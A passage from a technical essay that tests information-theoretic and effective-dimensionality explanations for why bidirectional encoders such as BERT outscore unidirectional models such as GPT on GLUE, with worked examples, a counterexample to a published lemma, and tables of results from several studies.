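A larger problem is that $Z^{\leftrightarrow}$ is defined as the joined vectors of two one-way readers, which describes ELMo but not BERT. BERT has a single set of vectors, which does not contain the vectors of a left-to-right model. The inequality therefore implies nothing about whether BERT's vectors hold more information than GPT's.

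A text made of two fair coin flips, $a$ and $b$, is enough to show this. Let the label be whether the two flips match.

| Network | Vector at $a$ | Vector at $b$ | Information about the text | Information about the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | $a$ | $a$ and $b$ | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Left to right joined with right to left | $a$; $a$ and $b$ | $a$ and $b$; $b$ | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| One possible bidirectional encoder | whether they match | whether they match | 1 bit | 1 bit |

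The left-to-right network already holds both flips by the second position, so reading backward as well adds no information. The encoder in the last row holds less information about the text than the left-to-right network does, which would be impossible if the inequality applied to encoders. That encoder is also the best of the three under the information bottleneck criterion, because it keeps all the information about the label and discards the rest.

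A right-to-left network does add information if the left-to-right network discards some. Suppose that the left-to-right network keeps only whether both flips are heads, which carries 0.81 bits. Adding a right-to-left network that keeps $b$ raises the total to 1.5 bits. But a second left-to-right network that kept $b$ would raise it by the same amount, so even in this case the benefit comes from having a second network that keeps different information.

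### Whether unidirectional models lose information

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a decoder-only transformer is almost surely injective, meaning that it maps different texts to different last-token vectors. The last-token vector therefore almost surely loses no information about the text. This holds both when the model's weights are first drawn at random and after any finite number of training steps.

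Take two different texts $s$ and $s'$, and let $r(s;\theta)$ be the last-token vector that a network with weights $\theta$ computes for $s$. The squared distance between the two vectors is

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

Every component of the network is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of its weights, so $h$ is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. The function $h$ is not zero everywhere, because some weights separate the two texts, for example by making one attention head attend almost entirely to the first token where they differ. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have zero probability of landing in the set where $h$ is zero. Gradient descent cannot move them there either, because a training step cannot flatten a region of weights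 into a set without volume.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, smooth activation functions such as GELU, and training steps of ordinary size. Two texts can collide, meaning they get the same vector, if someone gives two vocabulary items identical input vectors or rounds the weights to a few permitted values. Nikolaou and colleagues tested this prediction with billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions. In the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 families, even the closest vectors were much further apart than the $10^{-6}$ threshold for a collision.

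They also recovered texts from the vectors at every position in one layer. Their algorithm tries possible first tokens until one reproduces the first vector, then does the same for each later token in order. The text can in principle be recovered from the last vector alone, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

If the last vector identifies the text, then $H(X \mid Z^{\rightarrow}) = 0$, and the unidirectional model holds all the information there is:

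$$I(X;Z^{\rightarrow}) = H(X), \qquad I(Z^{\rightarrow};Y) = I(X;Y)$$

No representation computed from the text can exceed either value, so a bidirectional encoder can at best match a unidirectional model. For example, if the 3,700 training pairs of MRPC are distinct and equally likely, any network that gives each pair its own vector retains $\log_2 3700 \approx 11.9$ bits of information about them, whatever its attention mask.

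The same is true of an untrained transformer with random weights, whose vectors would be a poor basis for a classifier. Ordinary mutual information therefore cannot distinguish a pretrained model from an untrained one, nor can it explain a three-point gap on GLUE. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a bottleneck. *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* notes the same tension in networks designed to be invertible, which preserve information by construction and so seem to leave nothing for a bottleneck to remove.

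### Information that a classifier can use

An encrypted message has high mutual information with the plans it describes, yet it is useless to anyone who cannot decrypt it. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to motivate a different measure, which counts only the information that a limited observer can extract. Choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted classifiers, such as all linear ones. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach:

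$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[Z](Y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z)$$

Here $f[Z](Y)$ is the probability that classifier $f$ assigns to the correct label, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest loss without any input. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the result is ordinary mutual information.

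In the earlier example, four equally likely sentences describe accepting or rejecting a plan to keep or close a school. ELMo's joined vector for "plan" can contain both verbs, so its mutual information with the label (whether the school stays open) is 1 bit. But no linear classifier can give the correct label a probability above 50% for every sentence, so the usable information is 0 bits. If a bidirectional layer stores the answer in that vector as a single number, the mutual information is still 1 bit, and a linear classifier can use all of it.

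*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a representation can have high mutual information with a label but low usable information if it encodes the label in a very nonlinear way. Processing can therefore increase usable information, although it can never increase mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) compares this to how embeddings are easier to learn from than raw word sequences.

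The explanation therefore survives in a modified form. Bidirectional attention would help because it lets a network do more to combine distant words during pretraining, leaving less for the classifier to learn from labelled examples. The benefit should then be largest when those examples are few. BERT's original lead over GPT fit that pattern, though it was weaker in the rerun by Nityasya and colleagues.

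However, this explanation risks being circular. *Data Checklist* notes that a network fine-tuned with no frozen weights also counts as a permitted family. Usable information then measures how well the fine-tuned network predicts labels from the text, which is close to what a GLUE score already measures, so reporting that BERT has more of it would not explain why it scores higher. A more informative test would freeze the pretrained vectors, use a simple classifier, and compare models that differ only in direction.

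Nobody appears to have published such a comparison in bits. The nearest result is from Kowsher and colleagues, whose 2026 slides report that linear classifiers extract more from bidirectional representations at every depth, but give no figures. Similar probes by Feng and colleagues had mixed results. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measurement that scores individual examples. On GLUE, it could show which sentence pairs benefit from bidirectional attention. The score is negative for examples where a model would do better to ignore the input.

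### How FlowNIB estimates mutual information

Mutual information is hard to compute for vectors of 768 numbers, so Kowsher and colleagues estimate it with a neural network called a critic. The critic $T$ receives a text and a vector and learns to give a high score to pairs that belong together and a low score to mismatched ones. For any critic, the following is a lower limit on the true value:

$$I(X;Z) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\big[T(x,z)\big] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\big[e^{T(x,z)}\big]$$

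The second average is over texts and vectors drawn independently, so a few of those pairs match by chance. The limit equals the mutual information only if the critic is perfect. With four equally likely texts, each with its own vector, the mutual information is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats. A critic that scores matching pairs 1 and all others 0 gives a limit of only $1 - \ln(0.25e + 0.75) \approx 0.64$ nats.

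In the 2025 version, Kowsher and colleagues then divide the estimate for the text by the square of the layer's effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in which its vectors vary, so the result is no longer an amount of information. For example, two layers that both hold 1.39 nats would score 1.39 and 0.35 if their effective dimensionalities were 1 and 2. The division cannot explain the bidirectional models' lead, because their effective dimensionality is higher in the paper's measurements and their estimates are therefore reduced by a larger factor. But it does mean that the reported numbers are not the quantities in the inequality they are meant to confirm.

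One loss function trains the critics for the text and the label together:

$$\mathcal{L}(t) = -\Big(\alpha(t)\,\hat{I}(X;Z) + \big(1-\alpha(t)\big)\,\hat{I}(Z;Y)\Big)$$

The weight $\alpha$ starts at 1 and falls to 0, so training first favours information about the text and later information about the label. The 2025 version is inconsistent about what this loss changes. In the main text, it trains a small two-layer network on each layer's vectors after fine-tuning, but in the pseudocode it also updates the language model itself. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the procedure altered the vectors it was supposed to measure.

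The 2026 slides show that Kowsher and colleagues fine-tune the model, store its vectors, and then train the critics on the stored copies. This procedure is sounder, but it changes what their plots mean. In the plots, information about the text falls during training while information about the label rises. The information in the stored vectors is fixed, so any movement in the plots must come from the critics.

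Kowsher and colleagues' estimates of both quantities, averaged across layers, are higher for bidirectional models. The differences are modest for the text, where the slides' chart rounds the average to 3 or 4 for each of the seven models shown. If unidirectional models keep everything about their input, the differences cannot reflect lost information and more likely reflect how easily a small critic can match vectors to texts. That ease is closer to usable information than to the quantity in the theorem.

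### Task scores on 15 datasets

Kowsher and colleagues also compared the models' scores on nine classification tasks and six regression tasks, in which the model predicts a number. (The 2025 version mentions 16 datasets but lists 15, and the slides also give 15.) The bidirectional encoders were RoBERTa, DeBERTa-v3 and ModernBERT. The unidirectional models were GPT-2 and two recent families of small models, SmolLM2 and MobileLLM. Fine-tuning updated only three rows of each weight matrix.

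Besides ordinary pooling, they tried a method closer to pretraining. For a bidirectional encoder, they added a masked position and classified from its vector. For a unidirectional model, they used the vector from which it would generate the next token. These are the results for a selection of models with that method. The GLUE column is the mean of SST-2, MRPC, QNLI, RTE, CoLA and MNLI, and lower is better in the last column:

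| Model | Weights (millions) | Six GLUE tasks | All nine classification tasks | Regression, mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 435 | 93.1 | 84.73 | 0.184 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 92.8 | 83.95 | 0.294 as printed |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 88.5 | 79.95 | 0.206 |
| ModernBERT-base | 149 | 88.3 | 79.73 | 0.220 |
| MobileLLM-600M | 600 | 86.3 | 76.55 | 0.193 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 360 | 85.5 | 74.40 | 0.207 |
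| GPT-2 large | 762 | 83.3 | 72.07 | 0.279 |
| MobileLLM-125M | 125 | 83.4 | 71.92 | 0.205 |

On classification, every bidirectional encoder beats every unidirectional model, including some that are several times larger. RoBERTa-base leads MobileLLM-125M, which has the same number of weights, by 8.0 points. Over a third of that lead comes from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene, and another fifth from RTE. On the other five GLUE tasks, the lead averages 3.1 points.

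The regression results are much less one-sided. MobileLLM-600M has a lower average error than ModernBERT-base, and the two models with 125 million weights, RoBERTa-base and MobileLLM-125M, have nearly the same average error. RoBERTa-base is better at judging sentence similarity, with an error of 0.353 against 0.410 on STS-B, but its higher error on CRP, a dataset about complex words (0.431 against 0.312), offsets that advantage in the average. GPT-2's high average error comes mostly from one similarity dataset, SICK.

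Some of the printed numbers are doubtful:

- RoBERTa-large has a squared error of 0.603 on a dataset where every other model has 0.008 or less. If that is a misprint for 0.006, its regression average falls from 0.294 to 0.195, close to MobileLLM-600M's.
- On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, all 13 models score between 61% and 65% with this method. About 62% of the answers are "yes", so the models learned almost nothing from the training examples.
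- RoBERTa-large's accuracy of 95.8% on CoLA would correspond to a Matthews correlation of about 0.90, far above the linguistics students' average.

Even if the numbers were reliable, this comparison could not isolate the effect of bidirectionality. The models come from different laboratories and years, and have different pretraining text, tokenizers, architectures and objectives. Kowsher and colleagues also fine-tuned them differently. On MRPC, they trained RoBERTa for ten epochs (passes through the training data) at a learning rate of 0.001, and MobileLLM for five epochs at 0.003.

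In the reported results, models with higher information estimates also have higher accuracy. But the models fall into two groups, one high on both measures and one low on both, so other differences between the groups could produce the correlation. The correlation also doesn't hold for regression, where RoBERTa-base has a larger average error than MobileLLM-600M despite having higher information estimates.

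The choice of vector itself made a considerable difference. Classifying from a masked position instead of a pooled vector raised RoBERTa-large's average score from 80.14 to 83.95, with most of the gain on HellaSwag and another multiple-choice task. Both methods start from the same pretrained weights and texts, so the improvement is easier to explain as a gain in usable information than in total information.

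The slides mention an experiment outside language that may be better controlled. For two time series, bidirectional attention gave lower forecast errors and higher estimates of information about the target at every forecasting distance.

### Information about single tokens, layer by layer

Mutual information may be more revealing when measured for individual tokens. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita et al., 2019) used it to compare transformers trained for translation, CLM and MLM. In the CLM model, each vector lost information about the current and earlier tokens from layer to layer as it became a prediction of the next token. In the MLM model, each vector first gained information about the surrounding words and lost some information about its own token's identity, then recovered that identity in the top layers.

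The injectivity result implies that the exact numbers in a CLM vector still determine every token up to that point. However, the information that an approximate estimate can detect faded, and a classifier is limited in a similar way to such an estimate. This may help explain why BERT's final-layer vectors distinguished the senses of a word better than Llama's did.

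## The explanation from effective dimensionality

Kowsher and colleagues propose a difference in effective dimensionality as a second reason for the gap on GLUE. Effective dimensionality is the number of directions across which a network's vectors are effectively spread. This spread is one aspect of how the vectors are arranged, which matters to a classifier but does not affect mutual information. They argue that bidirectional encoders use more directions than unidirectional models, which makes the encoders' representations more expressive.

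### The definition

To compute effective dimensionality, collect a layer's vectors for many inputs and calculate their covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ of this matrix are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. The effective dimensionality is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

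$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If four directions each have a variance of 1, the effective dimensionality is $4^2/4 = 4$. If the variances are 97, 1, 1 and 1, it is $100^2/9412 \approx 1.06$. The vectors vary in four directions in both cases, but in the second, 97% of the variance lies along one of them.

Kowsher and colleagues use this ratio by default and also allow a version based on entropy. Other researchers count how many directions it takes to cover 90% of the variance. The three measures agree closely on these examples:

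| Variances | Ratio above | Entropy version | Directions for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 1.06 | 1.18 | 1 |

### The lemma and a counterexample

The theoretical argument again uses the joined representation $Z^{\leftrightarrow} = (Z^{\rightarrow}, Z^{\leftarrow})$, made from the vectors of a left-to-right model and a right-to-left model. Kowsher and colleagues state a lemma that joining the backward vectors to the forward ones never lowers the effective dimensionality:

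$$d_{\text{eff}}(Z^{\leftrightarrow}) \geq d_{\text{eff}}(Z^{\rightarrow})$$

Their only condition is that the cross-covariance matrix, which records how forward and backward entries vary together, is non-singular (that is, invertible).

The lemma is false as stated. Suppose that the forward vectors have two entries with variances 1 and 1, the backward vectors have two entries with variances 100 and 1, and the cross-covariance is 0.1 times the identity matrix. The covariance matrix of the joined vectors is then

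$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.1&0\\0&1&0&0.1\\0.1&0&100&0\\0&0.1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The forward vectors alone have an effective dimensionality of 2. For the joined vectors, the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, 103, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries, 10,003.04. The effective dimensionality is therefore $103^2/10{,}003.04 \approx 1.06$, just over half the original value. The entropy version also falls, from 2 to about 1.18.

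The last step of the proof is mistaken. Kowsher and colleagues show that joining the vectors raises both the numerator and the denominator, and infer that the ratio must rise. In the counterexample, the numerator grows about 2,650-fold, from 4 to 10,609, but the denominator grows about 5,000-fold, from 2 to 10,003.

The lemma does hold if the two halves have the same total variance $T$ and the same sum of squared eigenvalues $S$. Write $\lVert C \rVert^2$ for the sum of the squared entries of the cross-covariance matrix. Then

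$$d_{\text{eff}}(Z^{\leftrightarrow}) = \frac{(2T)^2}{2S + 2\lVert C \rVert^2} = \frac{2T^2}{S + \lVert C \rVert^2} \;\geq\; \frac{T^2}{S} = d_{\text{eff}}(Z^{\rightarrow})$$

The inequality holds because $\lVert C \rVert^2$ cannot exceed $S$ when both halves have the same $S$, just as the covariance of two variables with equal variances cannot exceed that variance. Joining the halves doubles the effective dimensionality if they are uncorrelated and leaves it unchanged if one is a copy of the other. Two networks that read the same text in opposite directions might come close to meeting these conditions.

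Even then, the result does not apply to BERT's single set of vectors, just as the inequality for mutual information does not.

Effective dimensionality also depends on the scale of individual entries. In the counterexample, dividing by 10 the entry whose variance is 100 raises the joined value from 1.06 to 3.98, although the vectors contain the same information. A linear classifier can compensate by multiplying its weight for that entry by 10. Two representations can therefore have very different effective dimensionalities even though they support equally accurate classifiers.

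### Measurements after fine-tuning

The measurements are separate evidence, since they do not rely on the lemma. Kowsher and colleagues fine-tuned several models on MRPC and SST-2 and found higher effective dimensionality in the bidirectional encoders at every layer. They give figures for one pair on MRPC:

| | DeBERTaV3-Large | MobileLLM-600M |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | bidirectional | unidirectional |
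| Layers | 24 | 40 |
| Entries per vector | 1,024 | 1,152 |
| Effective dimensionality, first layer | 8.73 | 5.38 |
| Effective dimensionality, last layer | 1.98 | 1.44 |

The difference shrinks from 3.35 in the first layer to 0.54 in the last, which supplies the classifier's input. The conference slides by Kowsher and colleagues repeat these figures but do not list the lemma among the paper's contributions.

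MobileLLM-600M has wider vectors than the encoder it was compared with, so width does not explain its lower effective dimensionality. RoBERTa-base also had higher effective dimensionality than MobileLLM-125M at every layer, but width could contribute to that difference because RoBERTa-base's vectors have 768 entries and MobileLLM-125M's have 576. The models in both pairs also differ in pretraining data and objective, so bidirectionality is only one possible cause of the differences.

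### Why a two-class task pushes the value towards 1

Fine-tuning on MRPC, which has two labels, favours a single direction in the final vector. The classifier computes a score for each label, and its prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, which changes only when the vector moves along that direction. The training loss falls as the network moves the two classes apart along it, and spreading the vectors along other directions doesn't reduce the loss.

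Suppose the vectors start with a variance of 1 in each of four directions, and fine-tuning moves two equally common classes to opposite sides of the centre along one of them, each 9.8 units away. This adds $9.8^2 \approx 96$ to that variance, giving the variances of 97, 1, 1 and 1 from the earlier example. The effective dimensionality drops from 4 to 1.06, while the classes become almost perfectly separable. With three labels, as in MNLI, the class centres can span two directions, so the effective dimensionality could be near 2.

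A low value in the last layer can thus indicate successful classification, so MobileLLM-600M's 1.44 does not by itself show that its features are poor. The model with the higher value was also more accurate on MRPC (94.0% against 87.9%), but one pair of models cannot establish a general relationship.

Kowsher and colleagues also argue that effective dimensionality should fall during training when the labels have low entropy. Their proof assumes that training reduces the information a layer holds about the text, but their loss function rewards that information. One of their experiments better supports a link between effective dimensionality and the output. They trained a six-layer network on a time-series forecasting task with 380 inputs and varied the number of outputs from 2 to 2,500. Effective dimensionality fell from layer to layer when there were few outputs and rose when the outputs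 far outnumbered the inputs. Effective dimensionality therefore partly reflects the task, and measuring models before fine-tuning would remove that influence.

### How tightly the vectors cluster

Earlier measurements on pretrained models seem to favour BERT. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 by averaging the cosine similarity between the vectors of random pairs of words. The average is 0 if the vectors are isotropic, meaning that they point evenly in all directions, and approaches 1 as they become more anisotropic and crowd into a narrow cone. All three models were anisotropic in nearly every layer. GPT-2's average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and then rose to almost 1 in the last layer.

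However, cosine similarity depends on where the vectors are centred, while effective dimensionality depends only on how they vary around that centre. The vectors (10, 1), (10, −1), (11, 0) and (9, 0) have an average cosine similarity of 0.99. They vary equally in both directions, so their effective dimensionality is 2, the highest possible for vectors with two entries.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced most of the clustering to a handful of entries, which they call rogue dimensions. They split the average cosine similarity into the contributions of individual entries, using 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. These are the results for the most tightly clustered layer of each model:

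| Model | Layer | Average cosine similarity | Share from the largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 11 | 0.506 | 88% |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.745 | 66% |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.885 | 76% |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% |

In these models, how tightly the vectors cluster does not correspond to either directionality or GLUE score. GPT-2's vectors are more tightly clustered than BERT's, but XLNet's are the most tightly clustered, and XLNet learns from context on both sides. RoBERTa and XLNet both have more tightly clustered vectors than BERT, yet they score higher on GLUE.

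The rogue dimensions also affect the models' predictions less than they affect cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual dimensions to zero and found that the ones that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that changed the predicted words most, although the mismatch was milder in BERT's last layer. Many rogue dimensions reflected a token's position or punctuation.

Some of these entries vary far more than the rest, which would also lower effective dimensionality. If 767 directions have a variance of 1 and one has a variance of 1,000, the effective dimensionality is only about 3.1. A value below 10 for 1,024-entry vectors could therefore come from a few entries with very large variances, even if the model uses hundreds of others.

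Later studies have not settled how encoders and decoder-only models compare. *IsoScore* (2021) argues that existing measures of isotropy were inaccurate and proposes one that does not depend on where the embeddings are centred. *The Shape of Learning* (2023) reports that anisotropy was similar throughout encoders but highest in the middle layers of decoder-only models, a pattern Ethayarajh did not find in GPT-2.

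*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tracked how far each token's input vector strayed from its average position during training. In Pythia and SmolLM2, two families of decoder-only models, frequent tokens strayed less than rare ones, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance. In EuroBERT, a multilingual encoder, the correlation was −0.2 for one size and 0.1 for another. Bernas and colleagues suggest that EuroBERT's masked objective or its balanced mix of languages could explain the difference. EuroBERT differs from the other models in both respects, so the result cannot be attributed to bidirectional attention.

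### Directions reserved for the mask token

Masked language modelling may actually leave fewer directions for representing ordinary words. *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling* (Meng, Krishnan and colleagues, 2023) found that an encoder trained this way reserves some directions for the [MASK] token and largely doesn't use them in GLUE tasks.

In one experiment, RoBERTa-base processed text containing five million tokens twice, once with 15% of the tokens masked and once with the text intact. In most layers, fewer directions covered 90% of the variance in its representations when the text was intact, and the difference was larger in deeper layers.

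Every hidden position enters the network with the same marker vector, apart from information about its position. By the last layer, the vectors at these positions must support predictions of many different words, so they have to spread across many directions. Meng and colleagues prove that if these vectors were always combinations of the ordinary tokens' vectors, repeated attention would draw all the vectors towards one direction, which contradicts the required spread. Some of the directions must therefore belong to the marker alone. The proof covers only the attention steps, leaving out the feed-forward steps and the residual connections, which add each step's input to its output.

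Meng and colleagues then changed the pretraining method to give those directions back to ordinary words. In their model, MAE-LM, the encoder receives only the visible tokens. A small decoder takes the encoder's vectors, predicts the hidden words, and is discarded after pretraining. MAE-LM had no shortage of directions on intact text, and it still used more of them than RoBERTa after fine-tuning on MNLI. They compared several versions on eight GLUE development sets, taking the median of five fine-tuning runs for each task:

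| What the encoder receives in pretraining | GLUE average |
|---|---|
| markers, as in ordinary MLM | 85.2 |
| markers, with the extra decoder added | 85.1 |
| markers, whose vectors are reset before the decoder | 85.9 |
| random words instead of markers | 85.1 |
| visible tokens only (MAE-LM) | 86.1 |

The extra decoder alone made no difference, so it does not explain MAE-LM's gain. Scores declined steadily as Meng and colleagues put a larger share of the markers back into the encoder. The average gain is 0.9 points, or 0.5 points without RTE. On MNLI, which is more reliable than RTE, accuracy rose from 85.9 to 87.2.

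This is the most direct evidence that freeing more directions can improve an encoder. But removing the marker was not enough to improve the score. Replacing it with random words avoided reserving directions for it but did not help, probably because wrong words make the context less informative. Replacing markers with plausible words had also made little difference in ELECTRA's experiments.

This finding alone would lead us to expect GPT to outscore BERT, because causal language modelling uses no marker and a GPT-style model therefore doesn't have to reserve directions for one. BERT scored higher even though it does have to reserve them.

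### Rank collapse under the two masks

The mathematics of attention also gives some reason to expect more directions in a unidirectional model. Attention averages vectors, so repeating it makes the vectors in a text more alike. In the extreme case, known as rank collapse, all the tokens have essentially the same vector.

With four tokens and equal weights on everything that the mask permits, the attention weights are:

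$$\text{bidirectional: }\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14\\\tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14\\\tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14\\\tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{unidirectional: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12&0&0\\\tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13&0\\\tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix}$$

The bidirectional mask gives all four tokens the same average after a single step, which erases their differences. With the unidirectional mask, the outputs still determine all four original vectors. For example, doubling the second output and subtracting the first recovers the second token's vector.

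*RankFormer* (2026), a paper on transformers for time series, proves that unidirectional attention preserves the number of independent directions among the vectors, whatever its weights. The weight matrix is triangular with positive numbers on its diagonal, so it is invertible. Bidirectional attention can reduce the number of independent directions. In one of the paper's experiments, all the vectors in a bidirectional network had collapsed to a single point by the fourth layer.

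An invertible matrix can still shrink most directions until they hardly matter. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) examines the equal-weights case with 512 tokens, using singular values, which measure how strongly the averaging preserves each direction. With the bidirectional mask, only one singular value is above zero, while the unidirectional mask also leaves a tail of smaller ones. The effective dimensionality, calculated from the squared singular values, is 1 for the bidirectional mask and about 3.9 for the unidirectional mask, a small advantage compared with 512.

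*Spectral Degeneration* also suggests the opposite interpretation from Kowsher and colleagues. Concentration in a few directions may help an encoder gather relevant information, while the additional directions may help a decoder represent many possible continuations.

Attention weights in trained models are far from equal, and residual connections and feed-forward steps help keep the vectors apart. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) cites Wu and colleagues' finding that attention masks and layer normalisation, which rescales each vector, together reduce rank collapse.

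Collapse within a text would not necessarily harm classification either. If every token in a review had the same vector, but that vector differed between favourable and unfavourable reviews, a classifier could still tell them apart from the pooled vector. Collapse would harm performance on SQuAD much more, because the task depends on every token's vector.

### Whether higher dimensionality causes better scores

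Suppose that bidirectional encoders do have higher effective dimensionality. It could still be a by-product of whatever makes them score higher. Researchers have tested the effect of spread by altering it directly, with conflicting results:

- *IsoBN* (2020) made the vectors of BERT and RoBERTa more isotropic during fine-tuning, which raised scores by about one point on seven language-understanding tasks.
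- *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) found that making vectors less isotropic tended to improve results, across three models and nine fine-tuning tasks.
- *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space* (2021) made vectors more isotropic after fine-tuning, which lowered performance. The same adjustments had helped on sentence similarity when applied to pretrained vectors.

According to the 2021 paper, the drop occurs because fine-tuning tends to concentrate information about the task in the dominant directions, so evening out the variance weakens the directions the classifier needs most. In a pretrained model, a dominant direction may instead carry something irrelevant, such as a token's position, and reducing its influence can help.

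Even the effect of ordinary fine-tuning differs between studies. The 2021 paper found that it made the upper layers somewhat more isotropic, whereas *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Language Models for Few-shot Intent Detection* (2022) found that training BERT to recognise users' intentions made its vectors less isotropic on every dataset tested. The two papers used different tasks, which may explain the disagreement.

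A more relevant quantity might be the number of directions that affect the output. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) defines such a measure. It computes how much a small change along each direction in a layer would alter the model's output scores, then applies the entropy version of effective dimensionality to those effects instead of to the variances. A high-variance direction that doesn't affect the output adds nothing to the count. The measure would be uninformative at the last layer of a two-label classifier, where it cannot exceed 2 for any model, but it could be useful in earlier layers.

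No one seems to have published a measurement of effective dimensionality on matched bidirectional and unidirectional models, even in 2025 or 2026. The paired models that Weller and colleagues released, which have 17 million to 1 billion weights, would be suitable. Measuring them before fine-tuning would show whether encoders have higher effective dimensionality under equal conditions.

To test whether the difference matters, researchers could then fine-tune each pair twice, using a penalty to lower the encoder's effective dimensionality to the decoder's level in the first run and to raise the decoder's to the encoder's level in the second. The method from *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* can increase or decrease isotropy. If dimensionality causes the gap, the encoder should lose much of its lead in the first run and the decoder should catch up in the second. If the scores barely change,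 higher dimensionality accompanies better performance without causing it. A penalty can also disrupt training for unrelated reasons, so the test would need a control run with an equally strong penalty that leaves effective dimensionality unchanged.

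## Attention pattern or training objective: experiments that separate them

Three kinds of experiment can separate the effect of the attention mask from that of the training objective:

- (a) Take a model pretrained with CLM and give it the bidirectional mask only in fine-tuning.
- (b) Do the same, but add a short spell of masked training before fine-tuning.
- (c) Change the pretraining objective while keeping the attention mask fixed.

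The explanations lead to different expectations about the GLUE score:

| Explanation | (a) New mask in fine-tuning only | (b) Short masked training too | (c) MLM instead of CLM, same mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal data and tuning | no change | no more than any extra training gives | no change |
| Context on both sides | higher, if fine-tuning teaches the model to use it | higher | no change |
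| Training objective | little change | slightly higher | higher under either mask |
| Mutual information | higher | higher | no change |
| Effective dimensionality | higher | higher | no change |

These predictions are inferred from the arguments, since their proponents mostly did not state any in this form. The last two rows follow Kowsher and colleagues' claim that bidirectional attention raises both quantities. Their predictions match those for two-sided context, so the experiments can separate the effect of the attention mask from that of the objective but cannot show why the mask helps.

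### Six variants trained alike

The fullest version of experiment (c) dates from 2022. Artetxe and colleagues pretrained six kinds of model, varying bidirectional attention separately from what they call bidirectional context, the use of text on both sides of a target:

| Variant | What it predicts | Attention in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| CLM (like GPT) | every next token | unidirectional |
| Prefix | next tokens after an opening stretch of random length | bidirectional within that stretch |
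| MLM, unidirectional | 15% of tokens, hidden | unidirectional |
| MLM, bidirectional (like BERT) | 15% of tokens, hidden | bidirectional |
| Mixed, unidirectional | hidden tokens and next tokens | unidirectional |
| Mixed, prefix | hidden tokens and next tokens | bidirectional within an opening stretch |

Four of the variants come in five sizes, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The prefix variant and unidirectional MLM come only in the two smallest sizes, for a total of 24 models. All were trained on 100 billion tokens of the same English text, with the same settings at each size.

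Artetxe and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on six GLUE tasks under each mask, classifying from an end marker. For each task they kept the best development-set accuracy from 12 combinations of learning rate and batch size. These are the averages:

| Variant | Mask in fine-tuning | 125M | 355M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | unidirectional | 83.6 | 85.8 | 87.2 | 88.7 | 88.6 |
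| CLM | bidirectional | 75.9 | 77.1 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 80.3 |
| Prefix | unidirectional | 84.2 | 85.8 | | | |
| Prefix | bidirectional | 83.5 | 86.2 | | | |
| MLM, unidirectional | unidirectional | 82.7 | 85.2 | | | |
| MLM, unidirectional | bidirectional | 83.2 | 85.1 | | | |
| MLM, bidirectional | unidirectional | 79.6 | 81.0 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 82.6 |
| MLM, bidirectional | bidirectional | 84.4 | 88.0 | 89.6 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
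| Mixed, unidirectional | unidirectional | 83.5 | 85.9 | 87.6 | 88.6 | 88.8 |
| Mixed, unidirectional | bidirectional | 80.8 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 84.7 |
| Mixed, prefix | unidirectional | 83.6 | 86.1 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| Mixed, prefix | bidirectional | 84.8 | 86.7 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 90.3 |

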